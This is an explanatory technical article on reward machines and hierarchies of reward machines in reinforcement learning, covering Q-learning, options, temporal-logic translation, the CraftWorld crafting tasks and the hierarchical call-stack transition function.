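# Hierarchies of reward machines: specifying history-dependent tasks and training agents on them

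## Tasks whose reward depends on what happened earlier

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Somebody has to write the rule that assigns the reward, and for many tasks the reward must depend on what happened earlier. For example, an agent whose task is to deliver coffee to an office should get no reward for arriving without it. A reward machine expresses such a rule as a finite automaton, a diagram with a fixed number of states and arrows between them, which gives reward according to which events have happened and in what order. A hierarchy of reward machines is a set of these automata that can call one another as subroutines, like functions in a program, so that a long task can reuse the machines for its parts. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition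 in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) proposed the single machine, and *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2023) extended it to hierarchies.

### Markov decision processes and Q-learning

The usual model of the agent's world is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition rule p(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function r(s, a, s′), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and the reward depend on the current state and action, and not on anything earlier.

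*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses an office gridworld, a floor plan divided into cells. The agent moves one cell at a time, north, south, east or west. Some cells hold coffee, one holds the mail, one is the office, and some hold decorations, which break if the agent steps on them. For now, we treat the state as just the cell the agent occupies.

A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for a policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of all future rewards, each shrunk by the discount factor for every step of delay:

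G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 adds 1 to the return if it arrives on the next step, 0.9 if it arrives one step later and about 0.35 if it arrives ten steps later. The Q-function q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. An agent that knows the Q-function of an optimal policy can act optimally without planning by picking the action with the highest value in each state.

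Q-learning estimates that function from experience. After each step from s to s′ the agent corrects its estimate Q(s, a) a little way towards a target:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here α is the learning rate, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. Suppose γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the current estimate for "step east" is 0.2, the step earns no reward, and the best estimate in the new cell is 0.8. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the estimate moves halfway there, from 0.2 to 0.46. If the step ends the episode (one run of the task from start to finish), there is no future reward to add, so the target is just the step's reward.

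With a table of estimates, Q-learning converges to an optimal policy as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state. In large environments a neural network, the deep Q-network, replaces the table, and this guarantee is lost. Q-learning is also off-policy, meaning that it can learn about the best behaviour from steps the agent took for some other reason. With reward machines, this makes it possible to train on several parts of a task at once.

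### Why "bring coffee to the office" does not fit

Suppose the agent is next to the office and steps in. If it picked up coffee earlier, the task is complete and the step should earn 1; otherwise it should earn 0. The starting cell, action and final cell are the same in both cases, so r(s, a, s′) must give the same reward. It therefore cannot specify this task, because the correct reward depends on what the agent did earlier.

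Q-learning on such a task averages over the different histories, so it does not fail visibly. If every arrival at the office ended the episode and a quarter of the arrivals came with coffee, the estimate for the last step would hover around 0.25, when the correct value is 1 with coffee and 0 without. In a cell halfway between the coffee and the office, the right move is towards the coffee before the pick-up and towards the office afterwards, but a policy that depends only on the cell has to treat the two situations alike.

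A reward of this kind is non-Markovian, meaning that it depends on the history as well as the current state and action. The obvious remedy is to add the missing history to the state, here as a flag for "has coffee". The reward is then Markovian, and ordinary methods apply. This is adequate for a task with one cup of coffee.

Adding history to the state by hand has two problems. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996), in *Rewarding Behaviors*, pointed out that it is often difficult to design a state space that holds the right amount of history. One flag is easy to add, but a task with a dozen steps, some in any order and some forbidden after others, needs many flags and rules for how they interact. The second problem, raised by Toro Icarte and colleagues, is that an agent with a hand-made flag still faces the reward function as a black box, which it can query for a number but cannot inspect.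 The agent therefore has to rediscover by trial and error that the task has two stages, which the programmer already knew.

A reward machine deals with both problems. Its current state u is the memory, so the reward is Markovian in the pair (s, u) even where it is not in s alone, and the learning algorithm has access to the diagram. Two working states are enough for coffee delivery. The machine gives no reward in the first state and moves to the second when the agent gets the coffee. It then gives a reward when the agent delivers the coffee.

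### Events, labels and traces

A reward machine takes events as input, rather than cells or camera images. Events are yes-or-no facts about the environment, such as "the agent is at the coffee" (they are called propositions in the technical papers). The office gridworld has eight events: coffee, mail, office, decoration, and four marked places A, B, C and D. The label of a time step is the set of events that are true at that step. A labelling function L maps the environment's state to a label. When the agent steps onto the coffee, the label is {coffee}; when it steps onto bare floor, the label is the empty set, { }.

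Eight events allow 2⁸ = 256 different labels, but only nine occur in this grid because no cell has more than one mark. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues also test their agents in a box of moving coloured balls, where events can coincide. An agent that overlaps a red and a green ball at once produces a label with two events.

The sequence of labels since the start of the episode is the trace. Traces separate exactly the cases that the cell could not. With the extra rule that the agent must not break anything, three short runs of the coffee task look like this:

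| Trace | Kind of trace | Reward on the last step |
|---|---|---|
| { }, {office} | incomplete: the task is still open | 0 |
| { }, {coffee}, { }, {office} | goal: the task is complete | 1 |
| { }, {coffee}, {decoration} | dead end: completion is no longer possible | 0 |

The three kinds of trace come from Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, who also set the reward to 1 for a goal trace and 0 for everything else. They assume that the trace and the current state together contain all that matters about the past, so a policy can, in principle, choose its action from those two.

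An agent can't practically keep a separate estimate for every trace. Nine possible labels per step allow up to 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, traces of ten steps, so the agent would hardly ever see the same one twice. Nearly all the differences between traces are irrelevant to the task. For the coffee task, the agent only needs to know whether it has yet to find coffee, has found it, has delivered it or has broken something, and an automaton records only that.

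All of this depends on correct labels. If the detector labels the tea trolley as the coffee machine, the agent is rewarded for delivering tea. Toro Icarte and colleagues assume perfect detectors but concede that this is unrealistic for many real problems.

### Options: actions that last several steps

"Get the coffee" is a sensible unit of behaviour, but it takes many steps, and a Markov decision process has only single-step actions. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, closed the gap with the option. An option has three parts:

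- a start set I, the states in which the agent may begin it;
- a policy π, which picks the actions while it runs;
- a termination rule β(s), the probability that it ends on reaching state s.

For the option "get the coffee", the start set is every cell while the agent has no coffee, the policy is a route to the coffee, and the termination rule is 1 when the label contains the coffee event and 0 otherwise. An ordinary action is an option that always ends after one step. An option's policy can also select other options, and training on a hierarchy of machines relies on this.

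Choosing among options takes a small change in the Q-learning update. Say that option o starts in s, runs for k steps and ends in s′. Along the way it collects r = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ, each reward discounted for its own delay. Whatever the agent earns after that begins k steps later than the moment of choice. One step of delay costs one factor of γ, so k steps cost k of them:

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α [ r + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o) ]

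The exponent lowers the target for options that take longer. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent can fetch coffee in either 4 steps or 10, with no reward along the way and a final state valued at 0.8 in both cases. The target is 0.9⁴ × 0.8 ≈ 0.52 for the short option and 0.9¹⁰ × 0.8 ≈ 0.28 for the long one. If each option were discounted by a single factor of γ, both targets would be 0.72 and the agent would have no reason to prefer the shorter option.

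Options help more when they suit the task. Sutton and colleagues planned routes through a grid of four rooms, using options that lead from anywhere in a room to one of its doorways. When the goal was in a doorway, two sweeps of planning with these options gave accurate values for every cell, while two sweeps with single-step actions gave them only for cells within two cells of the goal. When the goal was moved to the middle of a room, where none of the doorway options ends, the agent also needed single-step actions to form a complete plan. A reward machine offers a principled source of options because its arrows are labelled with the task's intermediate goals.

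### Where the idea comes from

Hierarchies of reward machines draw on two lines of research. The older papers on rewards that depend on history come from planning, where the program is given the transition rule instead of having to learn it. Bacchus and colleagues attached values to formulas of a temporal logic, a language for statements such as "coffee was requested at some time in the past", and gave an algorithm that turns the result into an equivalent Markov decision process. In *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011, first released in 2006), Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues built a software platform for comparing methods of this type. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) explains that these proposals need a specification language because nobody can list a reward for each of infinitely many histories,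 and that they all add information about the past to the state.

The other line of work concerns the structure of behaviour. Parr and Russell's *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines* (1997) introduced hierarchical abstract machines, which were followed by options in 1999. These machines are automata that call others as subroutines and restrict what the agent may do, so that it learns only what to do at certain choice points. On a navigation problem with about 3,600 states, ordinary Q-learning took 9,000,000 iterations to reach a level that their version reached after 270,000. Parr and Russell attributed the gain to the knowledge that a person had put into the machines, and the same caveat applies to any reward machine written by hand. Unlike a reward machine, which defines the reward and follows events whatever the agent chooses to do, their automata constrain behaviour and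 carry no reward.

By 2018 several groups were training agents on temporal-logic tasks. A common method was to translate the formula into an automaton and reward the agent when the automaton reached an accepting state. With reward machines, the designer could write the automaton directly and attach different rewards to different stages, and the learning algorithm could use the automaton's structure. A fuller account of reward machines from 2020 was published in a journal in 2022. That year, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues released a preprint on hierarchies of reward machines, which the machine learning conference ICML published in 2023.

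Researchers have also continued to specify rewards with logical formulas. When a formula is judged only true or false, the agent often gets no feedback until it has satisfied the whole formula, a problem that *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) addresses. *Do It for HER* (2026) specifies rewards in a first-order temporal logic, which can refer to objects and their relations, whereas a reward machine's events are yes-or-no facts.

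The abbreviation "HRM" is confusing because it has two meanings. Toro Icarte and colleagues use it for "hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines", an algorithm that trains an agent on a single machine by learning one option for each arrow in the diagram and a policy that chooses among the options. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues use it for a hierarchy of reward machines, which is a task specification whose machines can be nested to any finite depth. "HRM converges to a suboptimal policy" therefore makes sense only if HRM is the algorithm, and "a flat HRM" only if it is the specification. It is safest to avoid the abbreviation and write "hierarchy of reward machines" for the set of machines that call each other, and "the one-layer option method of Toro Icarte and colleagues" for the 2020 algorithm.

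## Writing a task as a single reward machine

The full coffee task is to get coffee and bring it to the office without ever stepping on a decoration. A designer can turn this description into a reward machine in four steps.

1. Choose the events. The sentence mentions coffee, the office and decorations, so the machine needs those three events. It can ignore the mail and the places A to D.
2. Draw one state for each stage the agent may have reached. Two histories belong in the same state if the rest of the task is the same after both. An agent that went straight to the coffee and one that wandered past the mail first both still have to reach the office, so they share a state. The coffee task has four stages: no coffee yet, has coffee, delivered, and broke a decoration.
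3. Draw an edge wherever an event changes the stage, and write a formula over the events and a reward on it.
4. Mark the states in which the task is over. "Delivered" is an accepting state, which stands for success. "Broke a decoration" is a rejecting state, because the agent can't repair the damage. No edges leave either of them.

The finished machine has four edges. The sign ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

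| From | Formula | To | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no coffee yet) | coffee ∧ ¬decoration | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ (no coffee yet) | decoration | u_R (broke a decoration) | 0 |
| u₁ (has coffee) | office ∧ ¬decoration | u_A (delivered) | 1 |
| u₁ (has coffee) | decoration | u_R (broke a decoration) | 0 |

If the current label satisfies none of the formulas on the transitions out of the current state, the machine stays in that state and gives a reward of zero. For example, if the agent visits the office without coffee, the machine remains in u₀.

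The clause ¬decoration keeps the machine deterministic, though it looks redundant in a grid where no cell has two marks. Without it, the label {coffee, decoration} would satisfy both edges out of u₀, and the machine would have no unique next state. The clause also affects the reward when an agent reaches the office and breaks a decoration on the same step. In the 2018 drawing by Toro Icarte and colleagues, the delivery edge is labelled just "office", so the agent receives a reward of 1. Their 2022 drawing adds ¬decoration to that edge, so the agent receives no reward.

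### The formal definition

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues define a simple reward machine as a tuple ⟨U, P, φ, r, u⁰, Uᴬ, Uᴿ⟩, where:

- U is a finite set of states, and u⁰ is the initial one;
- P is a finite set of events;
- φ(u, u′) is the formula over P that a label must satisfy for the machine to move from u to u′;
- r(u, u′) is the reward for that move, a single number;
- Uᴬ and Uᴿ are the accepting and the rejecting states.

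The formulas are in disjunctive normal form, meaning that each consists of one or more alternatives joined by "or", and each alternative consists of events and negated events joined by "and". A label satisfies a formula if the formula is true when the events in the label are true and all others are false. If two formulas lead from the same state to different states, no label may satisfy both.

The two earlier definitions by Toro Icarte and colleagues differ in several details:

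| | 2018 | 2022 | 2023 (Furelos-Blanco and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label depends on | the new environment state | the old state, the action and the new state | the new environment state |
| The reward of a simple machine depends on | the old and new machine states | the old machine state and the label | the old and new machine states |
| End of the task | no special states | terminal states, good and bad alike | accepting and rejecting states |
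| Condition for a move | a function of the whole label, with formulas as shorthand in drawings | as in 2018 | a formula, as part of the definition |

In the 2018 version, a machine whose task is over stays in a state that gives no reward. The 2022 version ends the episode, but a learning algorithm cannot determine from the terminal state alone whether the agent succeeded. Separate accepting and rejecting states provide that information. A machine that calls another machine also needs it to respond to the outcome. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) keeps this distinction, with exactly one accepting state and one rejecting state.

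A "simple" reward machine outputs numbers. The more general machines of 2018 and 2022 output a whole reward function r(s, a, s′), which the agent applies to its current step. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that a one-state machine of this kind can express any Markovian reward, so ordinary reward functions are a special case.

### Two traces through the coffee machine

Parac and colleagues follow a short run in the office gridworld, which in their version is 12 cells wide and 9 high. The agent starts at position (4, 6), steps left onto the coffee at (3, 6), steps back to the right, and moves down twice to the office at (4, 4). The coffee machine processes the run as follows:

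| Label | { } | {coffee} | { } | { } | {office} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State afterwards | u₀ | u₁ | u₁ | u₁ | u_A |
| Reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The machine reads five labels for four actions because it also reads the label of the starting cell. The reward arrives on the fourth action, so with γ = 0.9 the return is 0.9³ ≈ 0.73.

Now suppose that the agent takes a different way back and steps on a decoration:

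| Label | { } | {coffee} | { } | {decoration} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State afterwards | u₀ | u₁ | u₁ | u_R |
| Reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The episode ends there. Even if it continued and the agent reached the office on the next step, the agent would receive no reward, because no edge leaves u_R.

Parac and colleagues call a machine valid for a trace if it ends in an accepting state for a goal trace, a rejecting state for a dead-end trace, and a state that is neither for an incomplete trace. The coffee machine is valid for both of these runs.

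### Why the reward becomes Markovian

The current machine state u and the label of the current step determine the next machine state and the reward, regardless of what came earlier in the trace.

The agent can therefore treat the pair (s, u) as its state. Write δ(u, L) for the state that the machine reaches from u on label L. Pairing every environment state with every machine state gives a new Markov decision process, the product, with these rules:

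p′((s′, u′) | (s, u), a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise

r′((s, u), a, (s′, u′)) = r(u, u′)

The actions and the discount factor stay the same. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that any policy earns the same expected return in the product as in the original task with its machine, so an optimal policy for one is optimal for the other. The agent keeps a record of u and updates it after each label, so it doesn't have to build the product in advance.

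The 12 × 9 grid has 108 positions, so with four machine states the product has 432 position-state pairs. With four actions, a Q-table has 432 entries for the grid alone and 1,728 for the product. The agent needs to learn only half of the 1,728, because the episode ends in u_A and u_R. This increase is small compared with keeping an estimate for every trace.

The cell at (4, 5), directly above the office, illustrates what the extra entries are for. With γ = 0.9 and optimal behaviour after the first step, the values of two of its actions are:

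| Machine state | Step up, towards the coffee | Step down, into the office |
|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no coffee yet) | 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 | 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53 |
| u₁ (has coffee) | 0.9² = 0.81 | 1 |

Without coffee, the agent needs five steps if it goes up first and seven if it looks into the office first. With coffee, it should go straight down.

Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes*, write the product's transition rule as two factors, one for the environment and one for the automaton. The environment factor is the same for every machine state. Holding coffee, for example, does not change where a step to the left leads. An algorithm that treats each pair of environment and machine states as unrelated to the others has to learn the floor plan again for every machine state u.

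### Choosing the events

Events must be fine enough to distinguish any two histories that deserve different rewards. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) includes a grid with two coffee machines, one strong and one weak, where the agent earns a reward of 2 for bringing strong coffee to the office and 1 for weak. A single coffee event cannot express this difference, so the designer needs an event for each kind. The reward machine also needs two "has coffee" states, because the reward at the office depends on which kind the agent picked up earlier.

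Some events are changes, such as opening a freezer door, rather than conditions, such as the door being open. A labelling function that takes only the new environment state as input may miss these changes. For this reason, *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) lets the label also depend on the previous state and the action, and the 2022 definition does the same.

A designer can also put too much into an event by including the task's history, as in "the agent has already fetched coffee". The detector then has to store past events, which brings back the hand-made flag and its drawbacks. Unless the environment state already records what the agent is carrying, it is better for events to describe the current step and for the machine's state to store the history.

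### Reward at the end or along the way

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues reward the agent only for completing the task. This scheme is the easiest to get right, because the agent cannot get any reward without finishing, but on a long task the agent gets no feedback until the end. In one task from Toro Icarte and colleagues, a simulated running robot has to pass a chain of markers and gets the bonus of 1,000 only at the last one.

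Tasks with no natural end need rewards along the way. The 2018 patrol machine has four states, for visits to A, B, C and D in that order. It gives a reward of 1 at D and returns to its initial state, so the agent can be rewarded again on every round. Another task for the running robot gives a reward of 1,000 for each lap between two points and subtracts a small penalty on each step for large forces on the joints. The penalty depends on the action, so a simple reward machine cannot express it, and the designer needs the version that outputs reward functions.

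A reward machine can also give a small reward for reaching an intermediate stage. The coffee machine could give 0.1 on the edge from u₀ to u₁, and the agent could collect it only once because no edge leads back to u₀. In a machine with loops, the agent may gain more by collecting such a reward repeatedly than by finishing the task.

The reward on the rejecting edges matters too, because an agent that gets a reward of 0 for breaking a decoration may still risk breaking one. Suppose a five-step route to the office passes a decoration that the agent knocks over with probability p, while a safe route takes ten steps. With γ = 0.9, the short route has an expected return of (1 − p) × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 × (1 − p) and the safe one has a return of 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39. An optimal agent takes the short route whenever the risk is below 41%. If breaking the decoration gives a reward of −1 instead, and would happen on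 the third step, the threshold falls to about 18%. Marking a state as rejecting signals to the algorithm that the task has failed, but the designer still has to choose the penalty for failure.

### Formulas or full label sets on the edges

A formula such as "red" covers every label that contains the red event. If each edge instead had one complete label, the machine would need a separate edge for every label that should trigger the move. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues give the example of a task in their box of coloured balls, where the agent must touch a red ball and then a green one. The machine for this task has 2 edges with formulas and 64 with full labels.

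The larger number comes from the six colours, which allow 2⁶ = 64 labels. Half of these contain red, so moving from the first state to the second requires 32 edges. Moving from the second state to the accepting state requires another 32, one for each label that contains green. Every additional colour doubles the count, even if it is irrelevant to the task.

The gap disappears when no two events can occur together. In the office grid, {coffee} is the only label containing coffee that occurs, so this one full label covers the same cases as the formula "coffee". Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2026) note in *DeepDFA* that an automaton for such an environment can take single events as input instead of sets of events.

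When edges carry formulas, the designer must check that the edges out of a state are mutually exclusive, meaning that no label satisfies the formulas on two of them. The designer must also mention every event that should matter, because a formula such as "red" also accepts a label with both red and blue. In the stricter tasks of Toro Icarte and colleagues, touching any colour other than the next one in the sequence counts as failure, so the first edge has to read "red and none of the other five".

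### Translating a formula of temporal logic

Some tasks are easier to describe as conditions on the whole trace than as a series of stages. Linear temporal logic over finite traces (LTLf) is a language for such conditions. It adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". X means "at the next step", F means "at some point from now on", G means "at every step from now on", and a U b means "a holds until b does". A formula is either true or false of a complete trace.

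Camacho and colleagues write the coffee task as a formula with three parts, where "final" is true only on the last step of the trace:

G ¬decoration ∧ F (coffee ∧ F office) ∧ G (coffee → G (office ↔ final))

The first part forbids decorations, and the second requires coffee and then the office. The third requires that, once the agent has had coffee, it is at the office on the last step and on no step before that. The designer attaches a reward to the formula, here 1, and the agent receives it on every step at which the trace so far satisfies the formula. Without the third part, the formula would remain true after the delivery, and the agent would earn 1 on each later step until it broke a decoration. With γ = 0.9 and no end to the episode, a single delivery would be worth 10 instead of 1.

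The translation has two stages. The first turns the formula into a deterministic finite automaton, which reads a trace and either accepts it or does not. One way to find the automaton's states is to ask, after each label, what the rest of the trace must still satisfy. For the coffee formula there are four different answers:

| State | What the rest of the trace must satisfy |
|---|---|
| u₀ | the whole formula |
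| u₁ | no decoration, and the office on the last step and not before |
| u_A | nothing, provided that the trace stops here |
| u_R | a contradiction: no continuation can succeed |

Reading { } or {office} in u₀ leaves the whole formula still to satisfy, so the automaton stays there. Reading {coffee} leads to u₁, and reading {office} in u₁ leads to u_A. A decoration leads to u_R from anywhere. *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2026) describes a current tool, ltlfsynt, that also identifies each state of the automaton with an LTLf formula.

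The second stage assigns a reward of 1 to every edge that enters an accepting state and 0 to every other edge. The resulting machine gives the same rewards as the handwritten coffee machine.

If a specification contains several rewarded formulas, Camacho and colleagues run the formulas' automata in parallel, and each state of the reward machine combines one state from each automaton. Automata with m₁, m₂, …, mₙ states therefore give a machine with at most m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ states. For example, two four-state automata, one for coffee and one for mail, can give a machine with 16 states.

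A single formula can also translate into a very large automaton. In the worst case, the number of states is doubly exponential in the formula's length n, on the order of 2 to the power 2ⁿ. Errands that can be done in any order are a simple source of growth. The formula needs one short clause per errand, but the automaton needs a state for each subset of errands the agent may have completed, so ten errands need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. In the 2018 machine for delivering coffee and mail, for example, four of the five states record which of the two items the agent has.

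Umili and colleagues report that the automaton is often quite small in practice, despite the worst case, and that scalable translation tools exist. Automata can also be minimised, or reduced to the fewest states that do the same job. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026), which deals with the related logic for infinite traces, finds that minimising the intermediate automata can greatly speed up the synthesis of controllers. None of this helps with the ten errands, since 1,024 states is already the minimum for that task.

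Camacho and colleagues recommend reward machines as a common format for specifications written in many languages, including regular expressions and temporal logics that refer to the past. A learning algorithm then has to handle only reward machines, and a designer can combine rewards specified in different languages. LTLf cannot describe everything that a finite automaton can. For instance, a machine with two states can give a reward on every second visit to the office, but no LTLf formula can distinguish even from odd numbers of visits. Linear dynamic logic over finite traces (LDLf), an extension of LTLf, can describe every pattern that finite automata recognise. No finite machine can specify tasks that require counting without an upper limit.

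## Splitting a task into machines that call each other

A single reward machine has to list every stage of its task, even when another machine already describes some of them. For example, making a book and making a map both require paper, so the designer has to draw the steps for paper in both machines. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues point out that the agent may also learn the same behaviour twice. To avoid this repetition, they let an edge from state u to state u′ call another machine M. The calling machine moves to u′ once M has finished, and any number of edges can call M.

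### The CraftWorld tasks

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues use CraftWorld as their running example. It is a gridworld in which the agent can move forward or turn 90 degrees. Some cells hold a material, an animal or a crafting station. Each of the ten kinds of object has its own event, which is true when the agent stands on an object of that kind. The agent collects sugarcane just by stepping on it, so every task consists of visiting places in an acceptable order.

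The paper shows its events as icons. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues name five of them in their slides: wheat, eggs, iron, cow and sugarcane. "Rabbit", "workbench" and "table" are interpretations of three other icons, but the choice of names doesn't affect how the machines behave.

There are thirteen tasks. In the table, a "station" is a place where the agent turns materials into a product.

| Task | Height | What the agent has to do |
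|---|---|---|
| BATTER | 1 | wheat and eggs in either order, then a station |
| BUCKET | 1 | iron, then a station |
| COMPASS | 1 | iron and a second material in either order, then a station |
| LEATHER | 1 | rabbit, then workbench |
| PAPER | 1 | sugarcane, then workbench |
| QUILL | 1 | two materials in either order, then a station |
| SUGAR | 1 | sugarcane, then a station |
| BOOK | 2 | PAPER and LEATHER in either order, then table |
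| MAP | 2 | PAPER and COMPASS in either order, then a station |
| MILKBUCKET | 2 | BUCKET, then cow |
| BOOKQUILL | 3 | BOOK and QUILL in either order |
| MILKBUCKETSUGAR | 3 | MILKBUCKET and SUGAR in either order |
| CAKE | 4 | BATTER, then MILKBUCKETSUGAR, then a station |

The seven tasks of height 1 are defined using only events, and the other six build on them. CAKE can be described in three lines using other tasks, but writing it out in events takes a list of nine visits: three for the batter, two for the bucket, one for the cow, two for the sugar and one for the last station.

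### The machines for BOOK

The BOOK task needs three machines. The root machine encodes the whole task and calls the PAPER and LEATHER machines. Its states are b₀ to b₃ and the accepting state b_A. State names start with p in the PAPER machine and ℓ in the LEATHER machine.

| Machine | From | To | Calls | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOOK (root) | b₀ (nothing made) | b₁ (paper made) | PAPER | ¬rabbit |
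| BOOK (root) | b₀ (nothing made) | b₂ (leather made) | LEATHER | true |
| BOOK (root) | b₁ (paper made) | b₃ (both made) | LEATHER | true |
| BOOK (root) | b₂ (leather made) | b₃ (both made) | PAPER | true |
| BOOK (root) | b₃ (both made) | b_A (book made) | leaf | table |
| PAPER | p₀ (no sugarcane yet) | p₁ (has sugarcane) | leaf | sugarcane |
| PAPER | p₁ (has sugarcane) | p_A (paper made) | leaf | workbench |
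| LEATHER | ℓ₀ (no rabbit yet) | ℓ₁ (has rabbit) | leaf | rabbit |
| LEATHER | ℓ₁ (has rabbit) | ℓ_A (leather made) | leaf | workbench |

Every edge is now a call. Each call has a context, a formula over events that must hold when the call starts. Every label satisfies the formula "true". An ordinary edge, which only requires a formula to hold, becomes a call to the leaf machine. The leaf's only state is accepting, so it returns control at once. Calling the leaf with the context "table" means "just reach the table". A flat machine, like the coffee machine, is one that calls only the leaf.

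BOOK calls PAPER from two different edges, and MAP can call it as well. The designer writes the two edges of PAPER only once.

### The formal definition

In a hierarchy, the function φ of a single machine takes a third argument: φ(u, u′, M) is the formula that a label must satisfy for the move from u to u′ by way of a call to M, and it is false where there is no such edge. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues define a hierarchy of reward machines as a tuple ⟨ℳ, M_r, P⟩, where:

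- ℳ is a finite set of reward machines that includes the leaf;
- M_r is the root, which can be any machine in ℳ except the leaf;
- P is the set of events, which all the machines share.

The height of a machine is the largest number of nested calls from it down to the leaf. The leaf has height 0, and every other machine is one higher than the highest machine it calls. PAPER and LEATHER call only the leaf, so they have height 1, and BOOK, which calls them, has height 2. CAKE calls the leaf and machines of height 1 and 3, so it has height 4.

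The definition comes with four assumptions, each of which limits what a designer can write.

1. No machine can call itself, either directly or through other machines. Each machine therefore has at most one open call at a time, and the nesting can never be deeper than the height of the root. A machine that could call itself could nest calls without limit and use them to count, which a finite machine cannot do.
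2. A rejecting state in any machine fails the whole task. Some CraftWorld grids contain lava, for example, which the agent must never touch. If it does so while making paper, the BOOK task has failed too.
3. Accepting and rejecting states have no outgoing edges, as in the coffee machine.
4. The reward function of the root is the reward of the task. PAPER also has a reward function, which gives 1 on reaching p_A, but this reward only helps to train the agent on the paper subtask and does not count towards the return for making a book.

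Under the second assumption, a called machine can return only by succeeding. The edge from b₀ to b₁ has a single destination, so BOOK cannot go to b₁ if PAPER succeeds and to another state if it fails. The designer has to include any fallback, such as picking up finished paper elsewhere in the grid, in PAPER as a second route to the accepting state.

### The hierarchy state and the call stack

With a single machine, the current state u is all the memory the agent needs. In a hierarchy, the agent also needs to know which state called the current machine. For example, in state p₁ the agent has sugarcane and has to reach the workbench, but p₁ does not record whether the leather already exists. When PAPER finishes, the root continues in b₁ if the call came from b₀, or in b₃ if it came from b₂.

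The missing information is on the call stack, which has one entry for each open call. An entry ⟨u, v, M_i, M_j, φ, Φ⟩ records that machine M_i, in state u, called machine M_j and will continue in state v when M_j finishes. The last two parts are the context φ of the call and the context Φ that had already accumulated from the calls above it. For example, when BOOK calls PAPER from its initial state, the entry is

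⟨b₀, b₁, BOOK, PAPER, ¬rabbit, true⟩.

If a context consists of several alternatives joined by "or", the entry keeps only those that the label satisfied.

A hierarchy state ⟨M_i, u, Φ, Γ⟩ consists of the current machine M_i, its state u, the accumulated context Φ and the call stack Γ. An episode begins in the initial state of the root, with the context "true" and an empty stack. The context matters only while the hierarchy is processing a label, and it returns to "true" once the hierarchy has moved. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues left it out of the hierarchy state in a shorter workshop version from 2022.

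Between labels, BOOK can be in nine hierarchy states: the five root states, p₁ with a call from either b₀ or b₂, and ℓ₁ with a call from either b₀ or b₁. This excludes p₀ and ℓ₀ because a call takes the called machine past its initial state on the same label, and p_A and ℓ_A because a finished machine returns at once. The reward is Markovian given the environment state and the hierarchy state, just as it is given the environment state and u for a single machine.

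### When a call can start

A label that satisfies the context of a call does not necessarily start the call. Suppose the first label of an episode is {workbench}. It satisfies the contexts on both edges out of b₀, since it does not contain the rabbit and every label satisfies "true". But the agent has made no progress on paper or leather, so neither call should start.

The missing requirement is that the called machine must be able to leave its own initial state on the same label. If the first edge of that machine is a call too, the requirement applies again one level down, and so on to the leaf. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues collect all of this in a formula called the exit condition, which a label must satisfy for the hierarchy to leave a given state. It has a recursive definition:

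- for the leaf, the exit condition is the accumulated context Φ;
- for any other machine in state u, take each edge out of u, add its context φ to Φ with "and", and find the exit condition of the called machine's initial state under Φ ∧ φ. The exit condition of u is all of these results joined by "or".

For the initial state of BOOK, the calculation runs as follows:

exit(b₀, true) = exit(p₀, ¬rabbit) ∨ exit(ℓ₀, true)

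exit(p₀, ¬rabbit) = exit(leaf, ¬rabbit ∧ sugarcane) = ¬rabbit ∧ sugarcane

exit(ℓ₀, true) = exit(leaf, rabbit) = rabbit

exit(b₀, true) = (¬rabbit ∧ sugarcane) ∨ rabbit

The label {workbench} does not satisfy the last line, so the hierarchy stays in b₀. The hierarchy leaves b₁ on the rabbit, b₂ on the sugarcane, b₃ on the table, and both p₁ and ℓ₁ on the workbench.

### The transition function

The hierarchical transition function δ takes a hierarchy state and a label and gives the next hierarchy state. It has three cases.

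1. **Return from a finished call.** If the current machine is in an accepting state and the stack is not empty, remove the top entry. The calling machine continues in the state v recorded there, and the context goes back to "true". Then apply δ again with a blank label, one that satisfies no formula, in case the calling machine has now finished as well.
2. **Start a call.** If the label satisfies the exit condition of the called machine's initial state under the new context Φ ∧ φ, add an entry to the stack and move to that initial state. Then apply δ again with the same label, until the leaf is reached.
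3. **Stay put.** In all other situations, the hierarchy state does not change.

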